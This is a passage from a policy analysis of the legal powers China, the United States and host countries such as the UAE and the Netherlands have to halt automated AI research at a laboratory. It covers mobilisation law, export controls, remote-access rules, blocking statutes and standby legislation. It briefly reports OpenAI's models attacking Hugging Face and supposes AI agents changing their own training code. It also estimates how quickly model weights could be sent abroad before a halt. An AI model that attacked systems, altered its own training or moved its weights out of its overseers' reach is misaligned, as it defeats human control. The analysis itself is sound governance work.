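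An AI incident could still qualify as a cybersecurity incident, which the plan counts as an accident. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, would then coordinate the response. The plan also allows officials to stop work and production at the warning stage if necessary, and directs them to escalate quickly when an extreme event is unlikely but very dangerous. These passages would encourage an official who wanted to act early. But the plan requires such stoppages to follow the law, so the official would still need a statute that allowed one.

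### Mobilising a laboratory for defence

The Standing Committee revised the National Defence Mobilisation Law in August 2026, and the new version took effect on 1 October. It was the first update since 2010, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). The National People's Congress' *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010) covered threats to sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity and security. The revised text on the Party website Dangjian (2026) adds threats to "development interests", which is broad enough to include falling behind in AI.

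OSW's *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), a Polish analysis, argues that the revision of China's defence mobilisation law strengthens direct Party control and in effect removes state bodies from the decision. Formally, the Standing Committee still decides on mobilisation and the president issues the order. But the commission that coordinates mobilisation used to be under the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and is now under the Party's central leadership. OSW is probably right that the Party would make the real decision.

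Under the April 2026 draft of the revision (NPC Observer, 2026), governments from the county level up could requisition civilian facilities and equipment during mobilisation, possibly including a laboratory's, if state reserves cannot meet the need in time. Organisations with military research tasks would have to carry them out, and their suppliers of technology, data, software and energy would have to serve them first. Companies that refuse could be fined. The state would return requisitioned property after use and pay fair compensation for direct economic losses, which probably would not cover a laboratory's loss of its lead over a rival.

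The final law added expropriation, which lets the government take property permanently, to the draft's chapter on requisition. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* describes this as a greater power to seize private property. The law probably also covers foreign companies in China, according to a Kyodo report summarised by the Thai news site RYT9.

Some duties under the revised law apply in peacetime, including a duty for organisations to answer surveys about resources the country could mobilise. Tong (2026), in *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*, quotes Xu Kui of China's National Defence University as saying that this legal duty is new for the organisations surveyed. Officials could use a survey to ask the laboratory how many chips it has, though questions about its AI agents' behaviour would fit the survey's purpose less well.

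Mobilisation is meant to turn economic strength into military strength, so it has much the same weakness as Title I of the US Defense Production Act as a way to stop research. The draft lets officials control information networks and energy supplies and take "other special measures", which could include a shutdown. But a leadership that mobilised the country over a threat to its development interests would probably want the Shanghai laboratory to work faster.

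The National Security Law adds little to officials' power to halt one company's research. It requires them to start emergency plans and impose controls according to law, so they would still have to find the specific power elsewhere. It is more useful for compelling disclosure, because it requires organisations to give security agencies the help they need.

### Rules for services and unreleased research

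Most Chinese AI rules apply to services that companies offer to the public. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, let regulators ask providers about their training data and algorithms, and suspend services in serious cases. However, Article 2 excludes companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The measures therefore don't cover the Shanghai laboratory's newest model, even if they cover its older ones.

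The standards body TC260 issued guidelines in September 2025 on responding to incidents at generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). The newsletter AI Safety in China notes that they do not explicitly address risks from the most advanced models, but that the reporting channels they establish could later help with those risks.

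The Cybersecurity Law has included a provision on AI since 1 January 2026. Under it, the state supports AI research and computing infrastructure, improves ethics rules, and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision (Wang and Xing, 2025, *网络安全法完成修改*). The provision sets a policy but imposes no specific duty on laboratories. Much of it promises to help them progress faster.

An older part of the Cybersecurity Law would be more useful after a warning. If regulators find a considerable security risk in a network, they can summon the head of the company that runs it, and the company must remove the danger. The law defines a network broadly enough to include a private computing cluster, even one that does not serve the public. Regulators could argue that AI agents able to change their own training code create such a risk, and order the company to restrict them. An order to stop research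 on a well-secured cluster would be harder to justify under this provision.

China also requires ethics review for some research before anyone releases a product. Under trial rules in force since December 2023, organisations doing ethically sensitive AI research must have a review committee, which can suspend or end a project. Outside experts must also review certain high-risk projects, including highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. An AI system that runs experiments on other AI systems might fit that description, but officials would first have to explain how it endangered anyone. In most other cases, the committee belongs to the organisation doing the research, so it may be slow to stop a project the organisation depends on.

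Chinese authorities have stopped research on ethical grounds before. When the scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of two babies, within days they ordered him to stop. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Unlike a leading AI laboratory, his team was small and worked in a field where the government had little to lose by stopping its work.

Technology export controls would help secure the laboratory's methods. China keeps a list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence, and the list has included some AI technologies since 2020. The controls cover transfers through investment and cooperation as well as sales. They do not stop a Chinese laboratory from using its own technology within China.

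No Chinese rule in force clearly lets an official halt AI research because it is progressing too fast. According to AI Safety in China, one senior Chinese legal scholar wants comprehensive AI legislation soon and argues that the central government should have authority to pause the development of systems that pose existential risks.

### Party and ownership channels

Chinese leaders might not need a formal rule to restrict AI research. The Cyberspace Administration is a Party office as well as a state regulator, and its officials can call in executives and tell them what the leadership wants. Most large technology companies also have a Party committee, which gives the Party direct contact with senior staff, though it does not normally run the business.

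State investors hold small stakes with special rights in some companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained one of three board seats. Local governments have invested in several AI start-ups, and public money pays for some of the country's leading AI institutes. Officials could stop a project at a public institute by cutting the institute's budget or replacing its director.

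The state's ownership of infrastructure may matter more than its stakes in laboratories. State-owned companies run the national power grid and the main telecommunications networks. Chinese leaders could cut off a data centre's electricity by telephoning the managers of a state company, whereas the US government would need a statute that allowed it and would have to defend the order in court.

In theory, a company could sue under Chinese administrative law over a requisition or an order to suspend business, but the order would normally stay in force during the case. The courts work under Party leadership and do not review the Party's own decisions. If officials privately asked an executive to stop a project, there might be no written order to challenge in court.

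### What past interventions achieved

In early 2025, according to press reports, Chinese officials told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets or that American authorities might detain them. The parent company of the AI laboratory DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports. Officials did not publish their advice, so it is hard to tell whether it still applies.

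Officials also intervened in chip purchases. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in its H20 chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. That September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. In January 2026 officials reportedly approved some purchases of the more powerful H200, with conditions. The companies appear to have obeyed even though they wanted the chips, but their need for computing power probably helped to soften the policy.

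China used formal powers to block Meta's purchase of Manus, a company that makes AI agents. Manus's Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore in 2025, and Meta announced that December that it would buy the company for more than $2 billion. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began examining whether the deal broke Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment, and officials reportedly stopped two founders from leaving China during the review. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase under the rules on foreign investment and told the parties to undo it.

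These interventions are good evidence that Beijing can control people, equipment and deals. They are weaker evidence that it would stop research, because in all three cases officials were trying to keep Chinese AI strong or independent of the United States.

### Whether Beijing could make a halt last

One view is that Beijing could halt AI research at once, because companies have little hope of resisting in court. This is probably right for a single laboratory. The Shanghai laboratory's executives would take a serious personal risk if they ignored a clear instruction from the top leadership, and officials could cut off the electricity if they did. The weak legal basis would probably not delay the shutdown by more than a day or two.

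The opposing view is that local interests, dispersed computing power and competition with the United States would weaken the order. City governments have subsidised computing for local AI companies and want them to succeed. An official in Shanghai might narrowly interpret an order to stop "dangerous" automated research, especially if officials in a rival city seemed to be doing the same. Companies could also relabel their experiments as product maintenance or move them to rented data centres abroad.

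China's ban on bitcoin mining is a useful test because it too required officials to find and switch off computers that earned money for local economies. After the crackdown began in May 2021, China's share of world mining fell to zero in July and August but was back above a fifth in September, according to estimates by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Some miners had probably kept operating throughout and hidden their location for a while. Much mining therefore continued despite the central government's strong support for the ban.

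Frontier AI research would be easier to police than cryptocurrency mining, because training a leading model takes thousands of closely connected chips and a large power supply, while a miner can run a few machines in a warehouse. Officials could probably prevent large training runs for months. They would have more trouble stopping the search for better methods, because automated research also includes many small experiments that a company could spread over several sites.

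Competition with the United States mostly affects whether Beijing would issue the order at all. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), from 2017 China's leaders saw AI as a way to close the technological gap with the United States and regulated it very lightly. They have since added many rules, but the Cybersecurity Law's new provision still combines support for research with supervision. If China's leaders believed American laboratories were continuing their research, they would have a strong reason to limit their response to closer monitoring and better security. A lasting halt would be much more plausible if the United States had agreed to a matching limit that China could check.

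### Human control after the Shenzhen meeting

President Xi called for keeping AI "under human control" at a White House summit in September 2026 (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)), where the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). He repeated the call when he met President Trump in Shenzhen that November (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

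Officials described only one specific agreement. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

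None of this creates a legal duty within China. A leader's statement at a summit is not a Chinese law, and an understanding about military decisions would not cover a civilian laboratory's experiments. According to China Daily, the addendum to a Chinese AI safety framework already calls for ultimate human control. However, the framework is guidance, and companies can depart from it without breaking the law.

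Xi's words could still influence officials, because Party bodies treat the leader's statements as instructions about priorities. The Cyberspace Administration could cite them when it summons an executive, or turn them into a binding rule. Such a rule would have to define human control. The Shanghai laboratory could comply without slowing down if a person only had to approve its goals once a week, but if a person had to approve every experiment, research could go no faster than staff could review the experiments.

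## Computing power located in another country

Suppose the hypothetical developer runs its automated research in data centres in the United States, the Netherlands and Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). If the US government ordered it to halt this research, the developer would have to stop experiments in all three countries, but American officials could send inspectors only to sites in the United States. The Dutch and UAE governments might support the order, ignore it or forbid the developer to obey it.

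### Making rules and enforcing them

Extraterritorial jurisdiction is a state's claim to regulate conduct or property outside its borders. International law gives states much more freedom to make such rules than to enforce them on foreign soil. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory without permission, but left states wide freedom to apply their laws to events elsewhere. Congress could therefore make it a crime for an American to run automated AI research in Abu Dhabi, but FBI agents could not enter the data centre there without the UAE's permission.

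States usually justify rules about conduct abroad on one of four grounds:

- Territory: part of the conduct happens at home. An engineer in California who starts a job on a server in Abu Dhabi is acting in California.
- Nationality: the person or company belongs to the state. A company normally has the nationality of the place where it is incorporated, so the developer's Dutch subsidiary is Dutch even if the American parent owns all of it.
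- Effects: the conduct causes substantial harm at home. American courts have applied competition law to foreign cartels on this ground since 1945.
- Security: the conduct threatens the state itself, as when someone abroad forges its currency. A model that could attack the American power grid might qualify.

American judges presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise. This is a problem for a Defense Production Act order involving a data center abroad. The government could argue that it was only directing engineers in California, but the developer would reply that the government was allocating a facility in Abu Dhabi. Export controls are easier to apply abroad because Congress wrote them to cover goods after they leave the country.

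### Orders to the parent company and to Americans

The American parent company is the easiest target. A judge can order it to use its control over a subsidiary, for instance by replacing the directors or withdrawing their logins, and can fine it for contempt if it refuses. Courts regularly make American companies produce records that their foreign subsidiaries hold, so the US government could probably find out what the Abu Dhabi site was doing. To halt the research, officials would still need a statute that covered it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) might support an order for the developer to stop using servers it rents from a foreign firm.

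The US government can also restrict what Americans do abroad. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred them from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and some American engineers and executives stopped working for Chinese chip companies within days. But the Export Control Reform Act allows such rules only for activities connected to a listed subject, mainly weapons of mass destruction, missiles, and foreign military, security or intelligence services, and automated AI research is not on the list. Officials would have a better case for a restriction if the UAE's intelligence service had started using the developer's model.

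### Controls that follow the chips

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to some goods made abroad. It covers items that are the direct product of specified American technology or software, and items made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Taiwanese factories use American software and machines to make AI chips, so the rule can cover a chip that has never been in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, applied it to advanced AI chips in 2022, and expanded it again in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The version for advanced chips still applies worldwide, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

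The rule gives BIS more control over where a chip goes than over what its owner does with it. If a chip stays in the same rack and does the same work for the same owner, there may be no export or transfer for BIS to license. BIS seemed to accept this in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The guidance confirmed that Chinese-headquartered companies need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate. But genuine data-centre operators whose activities were otherwise lawful did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

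Officials have more influence before the chips ship, because they can attach conditions to the export licence. Under a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, BIS requires the recipient to check its customers' identities to prevent unauthorised remote access. The applicant must also list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. A licence for the Abu Dhabi site could likewise require the operator to stop automated research within 24 hours of a notice from Washington. This method would not work for the Dutch site, because exporting advanced chips requires a licence for the UAE but not for the Netherlands.

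Identity checks on cloud customers would help little here, because the hypothetical developer is American and officials already know who it is. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify foreign customers and report those training large models, but it had not finished the rule when President Biden left office.

The US government could also stop the supply of software updates and spare parts, but this would take effect slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about half of them because of faulty chips or chip memory. Even if each of those faults had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost less than 1 per cent of its chips a month. Without updates, the site would also become easier to hack, which is a drawback if officials are worried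 about theft.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could go to a third country to rent American-designed chips it could not lawfully buy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that remote use is not an export, and that advice covered rented computing capacity as well as software. The law firm Wiley says the new rule narrows that position but does not entirely reverse it (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*).

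The rule does this by requiring suppliers to get a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Morrison Foerster notes that operators must add together the computing power of sites that share work over a network, so they cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work between connected buildings.

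A data centre may also need a licence if it takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived. BIS has given those that already had such customers 90 days from 19 November to obtain one "or face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. An operator could reasonably argue that it imported its chips lawfully and that nothing moved when a new customer logged in. BIS would answer that its regulations have long treated a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer.

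The rule does not restrict the hypothetical developer, which is headquartered in the United States and uses its chips itself. Even the new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil exempts American-headquartered companies if the supplier files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

After a warning that AI is automating AI research, the US Bureau of Industry and Security could require a licence to use chips abroad for automated AI research. A developer with chips in Abu Dhabi, for example, would then need permission to send new chips there for that purpose, or to switch existing ones from serving customers to running experiments. Chips already running experiments when the rule took effect would be harder to cover, because their use would not have changed.

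In the rule, BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. These measures could put a lot of pressure on a host country that is waiting for more chips, but announcing them would not immediately stop an experiment.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January by 369 votes to 22, would let BIS require licences for remote access itself and penalise violations, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. A Congressional Research Service summary on CongressDocket defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under American jurisdiction over a network from a different location. Officials would first have to determine that the use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign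 policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

Supporters present the bill as a measure against adversaries. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy page, says it would close a "dangerous loophole". But the definition covers foreigners of any nationality. A Dutch engineer in Amsterdam who logged in to the developer's cluster in Virginia might need a licence. An American in California who logged in to the cluster in Abu Dhabi would not need one, and neither would an Emirati engineer working on site. It is unclear whether the bill would cover AI agents running on the chips, since an agent is not a foreign person.

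After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins). By December, Congress was considering remote access as part of a larger package on chips. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) had reported a move in July to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, supported adding them, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the package includes language on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. This language is narrower than the House bill.

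### Finding out where the chips are

The same package includes the Chip Security Act, under which the Commerce Department would require a way to check whether exported AI chips had gone to a forbidden destination. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. The department could choose between methods such as software location checks and periodic data-centre audits, and would have up to a year after the law passed to impose one. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that operators could move chips before an audit unless it came at random or at short notice. The objection is sensible, though operators could move a few smuggled chips much more easily than they could hide a cluster of 50,000.

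According to Faisal, Nvidia said at the end of November that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits.

After a warning, U.S. officials would learn from location data how many chips the developer had abroad and whether anyone had moved them. They would not learn whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. The location proposals, as these accounts describe them, also would not let officials switch a chip off remotely.

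### The argument about a kill switch

Foreign governments worry that the US government could switch off American technology. After the June 2026 export directive led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide, the European lawmaker Christophe Grudler said that the United States had "a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies".

Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats a cable with talking points against this idea on 16 July. *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the cable: "There is no government 'magic button.'" Rubio argued that pausing narrow uses of a model, or requiring 30 days of testing before a release, was not a kill switch. He also told diplomats to oppose "digital sovereignty" measures that restrict American technology companies, and to describe rival AI systems built from scratch as a waste of money.

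Rubio was right that officials have no button of their own, but a letter had been enough in June. The reference to a required testing period was odd, because President Trump's June order had made testing voluntary.

Countries that only buy access to a model over the internet are the most exposed to a sudden cut-off. A country with a data centre on its territory still has the chips, and if it has a copy of the weights, it may be able to run the model without the developer's help. The June episode therefore gave governments a reason to demand local copies and control. Rubio's cable may have encouraged them, since it promoted American companies' ability to build "large, independent AI infrastructure". An American halt order would achieve less as that infrastructure became more independent.

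### What the host state can do

A host government can order people inside its borders to keep a data centre running and send police to enforce the order. The UAE's constitution lets the state take private property for the public benefit if it pays fair compensation. In the Netherlands, ministers could try the Goods Availability Act, the law they used against Nexperia. The Act would better support an order to keep a data centre running than an order to shut it down, but it might not cover computing time, which might not count as a good.

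In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and American companies will operate much of the computing. The UAE promised to align its national security rules with America's and to prevent the diversion of American technology. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. These arrangements give Washington influence through future deliveries, but a promise to keep chips away from China does not oblige anyone to switch them off when Washington is worried about an American company's research.

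Some governments also have blocking statutes, which forbid companies from complying with certain foreign laws. The EU adopted its version in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It covers only the American laws listed in its annex, which include neither the Defense Production Act nor the Export Control Reform Act. The European Commission could add either law, but the Council and the European Parliament would normally have two months to object. The statute also has a poor record of stopping companies from complying with American sanctions. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, large European companies such as Total left Iran despite the statute, because they valued access to American banks and customers more than their business in Iran.

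China's rules are more flexible. Regulations issued in January 2021 let the commerce ministry order companies not to comply with a foreign measure it considers unjustified, without first adding the foreign law to a list. A company that suffers losses because another company obeyed the measure can sue for damages. These rules would matter to the hypothetical developer only if it had a Chinese affiliate or supplier.

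The United States and its allies had a similar conflict over a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982. President Reagan extended an embargo on pipeline equipment to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and Dresser Industries of Texas told its French subsidiary to stop work on compressors. When the subsidiary obeyed a French government order to deliver them, the Commerce Department barred it from receiving American goods and technology. In September a Dutch court ordered another American-owned company, Sensor Nederland, to fulfil its contract to supply equipment for the Soviet Union. The court found that the United States could not regulate a Dutch company in that case on grounds of nationality, effects in the United States or security. Reagan lifted the embargo in November.

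### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

Congress has settled part of a different conflict, over access to data stored abroad. In December 2013 a New York judge issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drugs investigation. Microsoft handed over records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were on a server in Dublin, arguing that the warrant did not apply in Ireland. The government answered that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States. A federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2016.

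The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act less than a month later, before the Court had ruled. The government then obtained a new warrant, and the Court dismissed the case. The Act requires communications and cloud providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. It also lets the United States make agreements with other countries that allow each country's investigators to send certain requests directly to companies in the other. A provider can ask an American judge to cancel a demand that would make it break the law of a country with such an agreement, provided the customer is neither American nor living in the United States.

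This settled what American law required but did not resolve every conflict with foreign law. Britain and Australia have agreements in force with the United States, but the EU does not, and its data protection law still restricts transfers of personal data in response to foreign court orders.

Congress could apply the same test of control to computing power, which would avoid arguments about where a server was. But the host country would probably object more strongly to a shutdown than to the copying of data. When Microsoft copied a customer's emails, the originals remained in Dublin. If the developer shut down its Abu Dhabi site, the UAE would lose the research, and perhaps much of what it had hoped to gain from the data centre.

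### When the host says continue

Suppose Washington issues a lawful halt order that covers all three countries, and the UAE tells the developer's Abu Dhabi site to continue. An Emirati company owns the building, the developer's local subsidiary owns the chips, and engineers in California normally control the computing jobs. The two governments have very different power over the people involved.

| Who | What Washington can do | What the UAE can do |
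|---|---|---|
| American parent | Fine it and prosecute its executives | Seize its property in the UAE |
| Local subsidiary | Work through the parent, or cut off American supplies | Give it orders and take over its servers |
| American staff on site | Prosecute them when they return, if the order covers them | Detain or expel them at once |
| Emirati staff | Very little while they stay in the UAE | Order them to keep working |
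| Owner of the building | Deny it American chips in future | Order it to keep the power on |

On the first day, the result would depend mostly on who acted first. The engineers in California could stop the experiments and cancel the logins of the site's staff within minutes. If the UAE had already told those staff to disconnect the site from the parent, the engineers could do nothing. The parent could then tell an American judge that it had tried to obey but a foreign government had prevented it. That defence would be much weaker if the parent had waited a few hours before trying.

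Within a month, the US government could stop chip deliveries, revoke licences and put the site's operator on the Entity List, which would cut the operator off from many American goods. The UAE would have to decide whether one site was worth risking the chips it expected for all its other projects. It might well back down, but the chips already at the site could keep running while it negotiated.

Automated research would also make the site easier for the host government to run without the parent company. A government that took over an ordinary AI laboratory would need hundreds of skilled researchers, who might refuse to cooperate. If AI systems already did most of the research, a small technical team might be able to keep much of it going.

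The Dutch government would need a legal basis to order the research to continue, and the developer could ask a Dutch judge to suspend the order within days. The *Sensor* judgment enforced a private contract, so it would help someone with a contract for the site's computing time more than it would help the ministers. If no customer depended on the research and the government had issued no order, the local managers would probably follow the parent company's instructions.

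If either host country had a copy of the newest weights, it could continue the research while the developer's American data centres stood idle, and Washington's order would have put it ahead. Without a copy, it would have valuable chips but would need another model to run on them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection can send that in about 13 minutes, so even an hour's public notice of a halt could leave enough time to send the weights abroad.

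Officials would therefore do better to secure the weights before announcing a halt. They could first order the developer to stop sending new versions abroad, and then to either delete the foreign copies or encrypt them and keep the keys in the United States. If the copies were encrypted, the Abu Dhabi site would need a key each time it loaded the model. Withholding the key would not necessarily stop a model already running, because the chips would hold a usable copy in memory until someone shut them down.

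## Existing law or a new standby statute

American officials would need a law that lets them order a halt, even if they carefully secured the model weights before announcing it. Some people want Congress to pass a standby statute granting this power before any warning arrives. Others think presidents already have enough power, or too much.

### The argument for legislating in advance

The case for a standby statute has five steps:

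1. After a research automation warning, a government may need to halt research inside a company within days.
2. No current American statute clearly authorises such a halt.
3. If officials stretch an older statute to fit, they may lose in court, and they can pick which company to use it against.
4. A legislature that starts drafting after the warning will probably finish too late.
5. Congress should therefore decide now when officials may order a halt, and on what terms.

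President Trump, free-market critics and civil libertarians all have reasons to reject the conclusion, but they would object to different steps.

### How quickly a government would need to act

The case for a power that works within days depends on how much faster research could get, and how suddenly. An evaluation showing that research is speeding up isn't enough to establish that officials have only days to respond. Suppose Congress needed 60 days to pass a law. If research was moving at twice its earlier pace, as METR estimated in November, the developer would make as much progress in that time as it once made in 120 days, which might be tolerable. At ten times the earlier pace, it would make 600 days' worth, or about 20 months.

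A halt may also be the wrong response. It could let a foreign rival catch up, and it might interrupt safety checks on the newest model. Officials could start by inspecting the company and keeping its model weights in the country. They already have fairly good legal tools for both.

These are good reasons to try something milder first, but weaker reasons to have no power to order a halt, since the inspectors might find that the company's staff can no longer tell what its AI systems are changing.

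### Whether current law is enough

Trump said in September that he already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. His administration had made a similar argument abroad. At the start of that month, all the G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise governments to apply their existing rules to AI instead of creating new regulators for it, according to Forkast. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said policymakers "do not need to approach each innovation in isolation".

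The best evidence for this view is Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's export letter of June 2026, which Anthropic obeyed the same evening even though the letter's legal basis was doubtful. A large AI company needs chips and export licences, so it may obey an order it could defeat in court. But a similar letter would not stop the hypothetical developer's internal research, and criminal law would not help much because the developer has broken no identifiable law.

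In 2024, Charlie Bullock and colleagues at LawAI considered whether the executive could use existing statutes to set up a full oversight regime for frontier AI, which would track and license AI hardware and license the creation and release of models. They thought officials could achieve parts of this, but that a complete regime would almost certainly need new legislation. They also thought presidents should not normally create something so significant without Congress.

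Later events have mostly supported LawAI's 2024 judgement. Trump undid both Biden's reporting duty and his export control on model weights, and the Supreme Court's tariff ruling made it riskier to rely on an old emergency statute for large new powers. The June letter is the main evidence against the judgement, but it set no standards that other developers could follow, and Lutnick soon withdrew it. LawAI was also asking about a permanent licensing system. A brief halt would require much less legal authority, so the judgement does not settle whether existing law would allow one.

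Free-market critics of the Defense Production Act (DPA) could accept that no current law authorises a halt and still oppose a new law that would, because they see a missing power as a limit that Congress chose to keep. This argument would be more persuasive if presidents respected such limits, but the administration has already used one old law to threaten Anthropic and another to restrict its models.

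### Court defeats and selective use

Officials who stretch a statute risk losing in court, as Truman did after he seized the steel mills. If a court blocked an order issued after a warning, the developer could resume its research, and other companies would have less reason to obey the next order. Officials can also apply a statute selectively, as they did in June when they sent an export letter only to Anthropic. Rozenshtein concluded that if the federal government intends to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should provide meaningful standards and a defined process.

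A civil libertarian could reply that a weak legal basis is a useful restraint, because an official who expects trouble in court has a reason to act rarely and settle quickly. Under a clear statute, the same official could single out a company that had criticised the president and still win in court.

Emergency powers also tend to last and to spread. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force 45 years later. In 2001 Congress passed section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let investigators demand business records in terrorism cases. Officials used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the section had never authorised this collection. Section 215 was due to expire in 2005, but Congress kept extending it until 2020.

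This history is a strong argument against a vague or permanent power, but a weaker one for leaving the law alone, because presidents can already improvise with broad emergency statutes. Officials might have less room for abuse than they have now if Congress created a narrow power to halt research and barred them from using other laws for the same purpose. Adding a new power without that restriction would give them more room for abuse.

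### Whether Congress could wait for the warning

Legislatures can pass laws quickly in a crisis. Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week, and Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A statute passed today might easily define the wrong trigger, so Congress could instead keep a finished draft ready and vote on it after a warning, when members would know more about the danger.

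But the Patriot Act, which included section 215, was also a long bill that many members had little time to read. A frightened legislature is likely to grant more power than it would after ordinary hearings. People who worry about abuse therefore also have a reason to want the law written early, even if Congress has to correct the trigger later.

### The bills before Congress

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 prompted two of the main bills. One was the AI Kill Switch Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants to prevent AI systems from causing "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

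The other was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced AI development. The sponsors published the bill on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

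Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as Lieu's bill. Obernolte's bill has five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June.

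The June draft covered audits, incident reports and whistleblowers, but its contents page lists no emergency orders. It would also have overridden some state AI laws for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act added emergency orders but left out the draft's section on whistleblowers, who might be the first to warn that AI is automating AI research.

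U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the oldest of the main bills, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require developers to join a federal testing programme.

| | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
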